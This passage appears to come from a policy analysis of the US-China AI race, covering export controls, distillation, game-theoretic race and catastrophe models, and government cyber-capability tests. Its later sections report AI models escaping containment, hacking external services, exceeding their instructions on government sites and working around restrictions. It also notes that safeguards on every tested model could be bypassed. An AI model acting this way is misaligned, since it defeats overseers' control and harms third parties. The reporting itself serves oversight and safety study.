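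The Chinese state can favour applications while some of the country's AI companies pursue frontier research. DeepSeek and Alibaba have both named general AI as their goal. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, a size that would make little sense if the aim were only routine work such as sorting customer complaints. Z.ai spent several times its revenue on research compute. Graylin describes Chinese AI as many companies competing for survival, and says that open release began as a commercial tactic. By his account, neither government had much idea what DeepSeek was doing before January 2025. The state can still put pressure on these companies whenever it decides that national interests require it.

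It is also hard to infer a country's aims from its behaviour. A country short of chips will concentrate on applications whatever it thinks about general AI, because applications are what it has enough chips for. If Chinese laboratories had as many chips as American ones and still built modest models, that would be much better evidence of a different goal.

### Whether heavy use has helped at the frontier

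The United Arab Emirates and Singapore have the highest rates of AI use, according to Microsoft's November 2025 estimates. Nearly 60 percent of working-age people in each country use AI, more than double the American share. Neither country has a model close to the frontier, which suggests that national deployment does not produce frontier research.

Small countries are unlikely to turn widespread use of AI into a research lead, but the reason they fail applies to large countries too. When someone in Dubai asks ChatGPT a question, the data and the subscription fee go to OpenAI. Any feedback from use goes to the model's developer, wherever its users live. A country gains these benefits from its own citizens' use only if they use domestic products, as most Chinese people do, unlike most Emiratis.

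China therefore offers a better test. Its laboratories have closed a gap that some experts put at three years or more in 2022, and over the same period hundreds of millions of Chinese people began using Chinese chatbots. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), written for a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that these developments are connected through two loops. In one, open release spreads Chinese models abroad and helps Chinese laboratories improve on each other's work. In the other, use in industry produces data for improving the models.

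The first loop is plausible, and Gul's description of dozens of Chinese developers building competitive models supports it. But that loop circulates published research and free weights, which a laboratory can share without having any customers. Downloads return very little information because, as Graylin points out, a developer can't see how people use a model on their own machines. The second loop has the same problem as the police camera and driving data. Data from a steel mill should improve a model's work in steel mills, but no experiment has yet shown that it improves much else.

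The timing is also evidence against the loops, because Chinese chatbot use took off after R1, just as Kimi's did after K3. Chinese users may still have made a modest contribution, but two other influences are probably larger, and they have opposite effects.

### Chip export controls

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened the restrictions several times since. Volz and Metz call chips America's one undeniable advantage. Limited access to chips affects Chinese developers' daily work. Moonshot, for example, had to turn away subscribers in July.

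Chinese laboratories have trained strong models with surprisingly little compute. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, GPT-5 took 66 trillion trillion operations to train and Kimi K2.5 took fewer than 6 trillion trillion. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored two points lower on the index. One explanation, held by Bloomberg's analysts, is that scarcity forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Another is that following takes less compute than leading, because a laboratory at the frontier runs many experiments that fail, while a follower can often learn from published papers and released models which ideas worked.

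Graylin argues that the controls have backfired. By his estimate, the gap shrank from more than a year to two or three months while Washington kept tightening them, and Chinese companies now have a strong reason to build their own chips. Meituan, for example, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese hardware. China's leaders draw the same lesson and call for technological self-reliance.

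The weak point in this argument is that a country can catch up in spite of an obstacle, and nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls. Graylin himself accepts that the controls have held back Chinese chipmakers in the short run, and that their best products are still one or two generations behind. Chinese laboratories also went to some trouble to keep using American chips, which suggests that they value them highly.

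Chinese companies trained models on Nvidia chips by renting time on them in data centres abroad. Older US rules mostly covered shipping chips, so a company in Beijing could send its code and data to a foreign data centre over the internet and get back a trained model. On 19 November 2026 the United States moved to close this route with a rule that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

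Early reports suggest a large effect. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K4 could slip into 2027. Moonshot thinks the time between its major releases could double. In the example above, lengthening the gap between releases from six months to twelve would raise the average lag from six months to nine, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. A company that has just lost its supplier has some reason to exaggerate, and Chinese developers may find other data centres or switch to Chinese chips faster than they expect. But if the forecast is even roughly right, rented American chips mattered a great deal to China's progress, and Chinese users were no substitute for them.

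### Distillation between rivals

Distillation may help Chinese laboratories advance even as the controls hold them back. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to distill Claude. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* that US federal agencies accused six Chinese companies in September of training on American models. Analysts told her that this was not the only explanation for the companies' progress.

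If each of the sixteen million exchanges ran to 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.3 percent of a ten-trillion-token pretraining run. Distillation on that scale could not have supplied most of the Chinese models' knowledge. It could still matter in the later stages of training, where much smaller amounts of good data change a model's behaviour. In the experiments with user complaints, 20,000 answers from a stronger model noticeably improved a weaker one.

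K3's results contain hints both for and against the idea that Moonshot copied American models. K3 beat its American rivals at front-end development, which would be unlikely if Moonshot had only copied them, so it probably added something of its own. But K3's hacking ability was far below its general level, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. That would make sense if American models refuse most requests for help with attacks, since Moonshot would then have had few such answers to train on. K3 might also be weak at hacking because Moonshot did not work on it.

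Chinese responses to the charge range from denial to indifference. Xi Jinping called for "openness" in AI development in July, as American accusations mounted. Graylin gives the fullest defence. He says that most or all laboratories distil from their own models and from each other, and that Chinese ones get caught more often because American models run on their developers' servers, which record every query. An American company that trains on the outputs of a downloaded Chinese model leaves no such record. He also doubts that theft explains the progress of a country that publishes more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers and has educated about half of its AI researchers.

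The point about records is good, and Cursor's use of Kimi shows that American companies also build on Chinese models. The point about researchers is weaker, because a country can have excellent researchers who also take shortcuts. Graylin's argument leaves open how much slower Chinese laboratories would have been without answers from American models to train on, and no public evidence settles that.

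A deployment lead makes a developer more vulnerable to distillation, because the more accounts it has, the harder it is to spot the ones that belong to competitors. Some of China's gains at the frontier may therefore come from the wide deployment of American models.

American developers have also been tightening their defences against distillation, at about the same time as the rule on overseas data centres took effect. If Chinese models now fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible. Comparing Meituan with Moonshot may help. Meituan trains on Chinese chips, so the rule should barely affect it, but stronger defences against distillation would affect it as much as any other developer. If Meituan's models keep up while Moonshot's fall behind, the rule probably mattered more.

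## Models of racing and catastrophe

A country or company a few months ahead in AI has a reason to hurry, and so does everyone behind it. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of how much danger this adds. In nearly all of these models, whoever arrives first keeps most of the benefit, but a catastrophe would hurt everyone. Each racer therefore weighs its full gain from speed against only its own share of the harm, and moves faster than it would if the racers decided together.

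Nobody can check the main numbers in these models against experience. The models are still useful here because anyone who builds one has to decide whether the danger comes from developing stronger systems or from deploying them.

### Skimping on safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures how hostile the teams are. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

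If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), where *e* is the hostility between teams and *n* is the number of teams, or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* = 1 and full hostility (*e* = 1), the risk is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the hostility between two teams removes the risk. If two fully hostile teams can see each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead.

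### Three laboratories in one takeoff

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models today's situation in more detail. The model covers several laboratories during a "takeoff", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. A racing laboratory starts with 45 percent for customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. The catastrophe in this model is loss of control.

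The danger in any month is

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*)

Here *F* is the capability of the best model so far, *speed* is how fast that capability is rising, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both terms. The first term, *h*(*F*), is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and it continues every month even if the laboratory trains nothing new. The second is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it ends when the training stops.

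Suppose using the current model carries a hazard of 2 percent a month and training its successor adds another 2 percent. Pausing capability research then lowers the laboratory's hazard from 4 percent to 2. Safety research can continue during the pause, and at Gan's baseline rate, a year of it cuts the remaining hazard to about 0.7 percent a month.

The training term belongs to the frontier research lead, since only a laboratory that is raising its capability incurs it. The term for use does not capture the deployment lead, because it depends on how capable the model is and not on how many people use it or what share of compute goes to customers. A laboratory whose own staff were the only users of a very strong model would therefore add far more danger than a company that served a mediocre model to a billion people. This simplification is reasonable for loss of control but would be a poor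 one for misuse, which depends on who has access and which Gan's model leaves out.

### Why they race, and what slows them

In the model, a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough hazard. If one rule bound all three laboratories, a month would have to cut the total hazard by just 0.0025, which is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. A laboratory racing on its own demands a cut of

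*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is that discount rate, *κ* is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. With three laboratories, the first part is 3 × 0.0025 = 0.0075. It is three times the discount rate because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. The second part is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.075, for fear of losing the prize. Together they come to about 0.083, or 33 times what the common rule requires.

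| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

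Gan says these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that three racing laboratories would spend exactly half their compute on capability research. The model therefore assumes an 18-month race and calculates how much a common rule would slow it. If the race instead carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the common rule still lowers the risk, to about 4 percent, but the gain is much smaller.

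The gain from delay also depends on safety research succeeding. If researchers learned nothing in the extra months, slower progress would only mean more months of living with a dangerous system, and even laboratories under a common rule would not slow down.

One careful laboratory doesn't achieve much on its own. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. Gan is also sceptical of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. If every laboratory had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the racers would raise capability research to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54 percent.

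That last result shows a weakness in the model, because 25 and 75 percent leave nothing for customers. Gan's laboratories lose nothing by abandoning their customers because their payoff doesn't include revenue, whereas Anthropic's customers now cover nearly all of its costs. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), considers whether compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research slows the frontier but preserves customers' service.

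More surprisingly, openness is beneficial in the model. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that in practice laboratories release their findings late, and foreign rivals can read them too. The model also omits the danger from criminals who read them.

### Danger from building and danger from keeping

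Two models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh make different assumptions about where the danger comes from. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) assumes that all of it comes from development. Once both firms stop developing, the risk ends, and they go on earning money from what they have already built. On that assumption, a deployment lead is harmless, however large it becomes.

Two months later, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumed instead that society can safely handle AI up to some level, which rises steadily as safety research advances. There is danger whenever the best model is above that level. If the best model is three units above it and safety advances by half a unit a month, a complete pause still leaves six months of danger. The two firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, the leader goes only a limited distance beyond the safe level, then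 waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate risk, either outcome can occur.

In the second model, deployment is also a source of information. If a firm can temporarily hide its best AI system, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. A deployment lead is visible to everyone, but a research lead may not be, as when Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public.

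### The case for a decisive strategic advantage

Racing makes the most sense if the winner gets a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the argument that the winner would get one, then criticise it. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. According to the argument, AGI could do most or all work, and huge numbers of such systems could speed up science and industry. The resulting economic and technological superiority would bring military superiority. If AI also speeds up AI research, a small lead could become a large one before anyone else catches up.

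One model treats the choice between racing and holding back as a game between two states. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

Their main objection is that the lead would probably have to be large. If capability came in numbered levels, a state with level-30 AI might dominate one with level-15 AI, but it is much less clear that it could dominate one with level-29 AI. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that a country can turn AI advances quickly into military dominance, because military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons such as drones. On that view, a frontier research lead would need a deployment lead in factories and armies to become decisive.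 The objection relied partly on slow progress in robotics, so it looks weaker after the advances of 2026.

Followers also catch up with fewer resources, because extra compute and data bring diminishing returns at the frontier and a follower can distil the leader's model or steal it. People generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where a company at level 5 can withstand the best-resourced state operations. A state that expected a rival to dominate it might sabotage the rival's data centres or fire missiles at them.

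The best reply is that AI research could accelerate so fast that followers never catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that the same acceleration makes people more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no state has the advantage. That is a good reason not to rely on an explosion of progress, but a state that moved fast could still gain the advantage if it was lucky enough to keep control.

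After these arguments they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 and the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1. But racing still never does worse than holding back. Both choices give 3 if the rival holds back, and racing gives 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. The case for restraint therefore depends on their further claim that one state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. In October 2026 Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence, which would leave room for restraint to influence it.

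An American government project to dominate AI would need more than a large research lead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists seven challenges for such a project, including keeping the lead, avoiding war, keeping control of the AI and converting better AI into a decisive advantage. If the project had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting each challenge, it would have about a 21 percent chance of meeting all seven. The challenges are surely not independent, since very strong AI would help with several of them, so the real figure could be a good deal higher.

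Fear of a decisive advantage can be dangerous whether or not the advantage is achievable. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might act rashly in a crisis because it feared that AI could find its nuclear submarines, even if the fear was unfounded.

### Whether a shared catastrophe deters anyone

It seems natural that a big enough disaster would frighten everyone into slowing down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two states can each deploy AGI first or let the other do so. Let *V* be the value of safe AGI, *π* the chance that it is safe, *D* the harm of a catastrophe to each state, *I* the cost of deploying, and *S* the share of the value that goes to the state that comes second. The expected payoffs are

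- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both roles, so *D* cancels out when a state chooses between them.

Suppose the chance of safety is one half, deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs each state 100, and the second state gets nothing. Leading is better than following if AGI is worth more than 20, but a leader can expect to gain only if AGI is worth more than 120. Between these values, both states rush to deploy even though they expect to end up worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens the region. If it costs each state 200, the upper limit rises to 220 and the lower limit stays at 20.

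The algebra is right, but it depends on the follower facing exactly the same chance of ruin as the leader. That holds if the rival is about to deploy an equally unsafe system anyway. If one state's restraint allowed a year of safety research, or persuaded the other to wait, the follower's chance of ruin would be smaller and *D* would no longer cancel. Tan describes the end of a race already under way, and the states in the model never compare their payoffs with those in a world where neither deploys.

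Models that let competitors stop give different answers. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm facing high risk prefers to stop as long as its rival stops too, and if each can immediately see when the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states choose between pausing and racing, which carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe is bad enough compared with losing, both pause, or would pause if they trusted each other. States are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. When one is well ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

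There is a little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' position in the race and their rivals' behaviour affected how safely they played. These patterns came from exploratory analysis, and the danger in the game fell only on the player who took the risk. So the experiment supports the worry that laggards will be less careful, but it can't show whether a shared catastrophe would deter them.

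Tan is probably right about a government that is certain its rival will deploy, but for most of a race a government can only guess whether its rival will do so.

### Who meets a dangerous capability first

Most of these models concern developers who are nearly equal, but real developers have very different budgets. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts from the fact that training an AI model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper as chips and methods improve. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

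As training costs fall, more developers can afford any given level of performance, and every developer gets more performance for the same money. For example, if the first model able to help someone make a biological weapon costs $1 billion to train, and that cost falls tenfold every two years, developers with $100 million can train such a model after two years, and those with $10 million after four. Meanwhile, the developers who can spend $1 billion have moved on to stronger models. The best-funded developers therefore reach each dangerous capability before the others do.

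The delay before a new capability spreads gives governments time to start by watching a few large developers. Those developers can also use the capability for defence before others have it, for example by finding and repairing software flaws. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in biology, where attacking could be much easier than defending. The delay is also shorter if the leader publishes its model's weights, and recent open-weight models have trailed the frontier by months rather than years.

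A frontier research lead largely determines who faces a new danger first, while deployment decisions affect how soon everyone else faces it. The link to funding is looser than the model implies, since Anthropic took first place after years with fewer chips than OpenAI.

### If the prize were market share

A race between companies for customers could be safer than a race between governments for domination. Gan models a race for commercial leadership, in which the danger depends on how much arriving early helps to win.

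| Change to the race between three laboratories | Compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| A head start matters half as much | 8% | 49% |
| A head start matters twice as much | 95% | 81% |
| The prize is a quarter of the laboratories' future value, not half | 8% | 49% |

If a company wins users mainly through low prices or apps those users already have, as Meta did, being a few months early matters little, and the laboratories in the model do far less capability research. But if customers buy whichever AI system is strongest, as many businesses that use Claude for software seem to, laboratories competing for market share still race to build the strongest one.

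Markets also usually leave something for second place. Armstrong and colleagues' result suggests that this helps, because losing customers to a rival is much less bad than a disaster, and less hostile teams take more care. But Tan's formula suggests that a small share is not enough. In the example above, if the second state received a fifth of the value, the point at which both rush to deploy would rise only from 20 to about 33. The suicide region closes only when the second state gets about 45 percent. Tan proposes profit-sharing agreements known as windfall clauses.

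Competition for customers can shift the rush from training to release, so that more people use poorly tested systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. Pilz and colleagues add that network effects or economies of scale may let a company keep its customers after its models stop being the best. If so, early market share would be worth more, and companies would have more reason to rush. Evidence from web search and chatbots suggests that AI products have only weak network effects, so this may not add much pressure.

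Market share also poorly describes what states want. A government that fears domination by a rival would not feel much safer with a guaranteed fifth of the market, so these results apply better to competition between American companies than to competition between the United States and China.

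## Capability tests, incidents and war games

Models of AI races rest on assumptions about where danger comes from. Gan's model, for example, ties danger to the capability of the best AI and ignores how many people use it. Government tests, incident reports and records of military use now provide a rough check on such assumptions. The best evidence is about hacking, because testers can let an AI attack a simulated network and see whether it breaks in.

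### How well Kimi K3 could hack

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on general tests when it appeared in July 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, then checked whether it was as good at attacking computers. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in turning each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages into an attack. The stages range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. K3 still scored 32 percent because the test gives credit for earlier stages. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American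 average as 76.2 percent.

K3 failed all 41 tasks, so its true success rate on such tasks is probably below 7 percent, against roughly 50 percent for the best American models. The rate may not be zero, since a model with a 7 percent chance on each task would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty. All the flaws are in one piece of software, so K3 might do better or worse against others.

The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. But K3 did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable closed models (those whose developers keep the parameters private). With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under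 1 percent to about 45 percent.

An attacker with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt would have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. This assumes that a failed attempt doesn't hurt the attacker, which is true in The Last Ones because nobody defends the network and nothing happens when an alarm goes off. The testers had also deliberately left a route through the network. They concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

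The comparison understates K3's value to criminals in one way. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which are active in the public versions. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and the hardened network

In December 2026 AISI reported a much more alarming result, from American models. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no weak path for the model to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

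AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares three OpenAI models. The times and costs below are from Constantin.

| Model | Completed runs that broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its test networks before.

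Real attacks would be harder in some respects, because AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests against real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier.

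OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction alone. AISI said that the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's judgment that both Astra models qualify. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Seven months later, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a much better protected network in every attempt.

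AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, whoever holds the frontier research lead will usually be the first to have a dangerous new hacking ability, whether or not they want one. But general ability is only loosely linked to hacking ability. K3 was much worse at hacking than its general scores suggested, while CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a February 2026 model at hacking but only a December 2025 model overall.

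### How quickly open-weight models catch up

A frontier laboratory can restrict how the public uses its closed model, but not how people use an open-weight model that matches it a few months later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that lag for cyber capabilities.

The main evidence is a set of 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. K3 fits this estimate, since it came out five months after Opus 4.6 and averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, about the same as Opus 4.6's 16.

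The set has only eight expert-level tasks, so it gives little evidence about the hardest attacks. GLM-5.2 also matched models from before the April jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a leader four months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as its follower can, and a leader seven months ahead, 2.8 times as long. Recent models have exceeded the trend, which makes the difference larger.

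Open-weight models are cheaper, which partly makes up for the lag. A long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Claude. The extra attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls.

If the lag holds, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability between about March and June 2027. The November restrictions on Chinese developers' access to chips could delay that.

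### Time for defenders

AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that leading developers can fix software flaws before others can exploit them. This requires the developer to keep its model closed and give early access to the maintainers of important software, so that an equally capable open-weight model finds fewer flaws when it is released. On this argument, a long frontier research lead makes the world safer, provided the leader shares its model with defenders.

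New Zealand's NCSC reports in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that Mythos has found thousands of serious flaws, and adds that attackers will also be able to use such discoveries. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a British unit that is testing frontier models as tools for defending government systems.

The main objection is that finding a flaw doesn't remove it from every computer. The NCSC forecast a divide by 2027 between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. A hospital that runs equipment whose maker no longer issues updates gains nothing from a few months' warning. A published patch can increase the hospital's risk, because it shows attackers where the flaw is. ExploitBench measures much the same skill of working from a patch to an attack, since it gives the model both the flawed software and the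 patch.

The argument also assumes that attackers can't use the closed model in the meantime. By December 2025, AISI had found that people could get around the safeguards of every model it tested, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). A state might also steal the model from its developer, and in either case the attacker would get the new ability with no lag.

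Open-weight models help defenders as well. The AI company Hugging Face used them to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July, The Decoder reports. Closed models can refuse work that looks like hacking, even when the user is trying to stop an attack. A rule against strong open-weight models would therefore also deprive smaller defenders of a useful tool.

A lag of four to seven months probably helps large software companies and governments, which can repair their systems quickly. It helps less in the parts of the economy that adopt new technology slowest, including many hospitals, water companies and local councils. The lag also protects people only while regulators can influence the companies with the strongest models. Clark points out in *Import AI 465* that most ideas about AI policy assume a small number of controllable developers, and that releasing the weights of a model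 as capable as K3 undermines this assumption.

### Whether biology follows the same pattern

The best closed models have also become very strong in biology. After testing more than 30 systems, AISI concluded in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of biology and chemistry. The earlier *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) asked practical questions about problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent.

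AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag covers only hacking. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that the gap may be smaller in science.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Turning known flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21% | 57% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39% | 66% |
| Science olympiad questions (FrontierScience) | 75% | 83% |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 91% | 93% |

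These science questions cover physics and chemistry as well as biology, and they don't concern weapons. The graduate questions are also too easy to tell strong models apart. Still, an open-weight model that has nearly caught up on scientific knowledge could be close behind on some dangerous knowledge too, unless its developer left that material out of the training data.

GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether a model answered and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were correct, so the test is evidence about safeguards and not about ability.

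Making a biological weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, so a model that scores well on written questions may not help a beginner much in a laboratory. Simulated networks test cyberattack ability more directly, because the model carries out the attack.

Pilz and colleagues' doubt about biology applies to this lag too. A software company can release a fix within days, but a new vaccine takes months to develop, test and manufacture. The danger may also come from specialised models that are not at the frontier of general capability. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous data before training was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that further training by someone else might undo it.

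### Incidents in research and testing

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in September 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) traces the pause to 20 September, when an internal research model found a gap in the network filtering around its restricted training environment. The model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI's emergency shut-off failed.

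OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing other incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). One agent found keys that software developers use to get data from the Department of Education, but it collected only public information. Another took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere online without being told to.

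This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. In July its models had left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. The company then introduced monitoring that would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying and give them another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the work (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that by November the company could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The company had also ended live internet access during frontier training.

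The model that escaped on 20 September had no customers, so the danger did not depend on OpenAI's billion users. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had already warned that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. This supports Gan's assumption, at least for loss of control.

Persistence may be part of the reason. A model that keeps trying for hours has more chances to find a way round a restriction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks that failed in new ways when a limited number of staff used it. The tests before deployment had missed these failures, so OpenAI suspended access and wrote new tests. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that in September the company also held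 back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent but was too prone to unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of incidents from testing and staff use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), released in October, describes four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
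- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a payment
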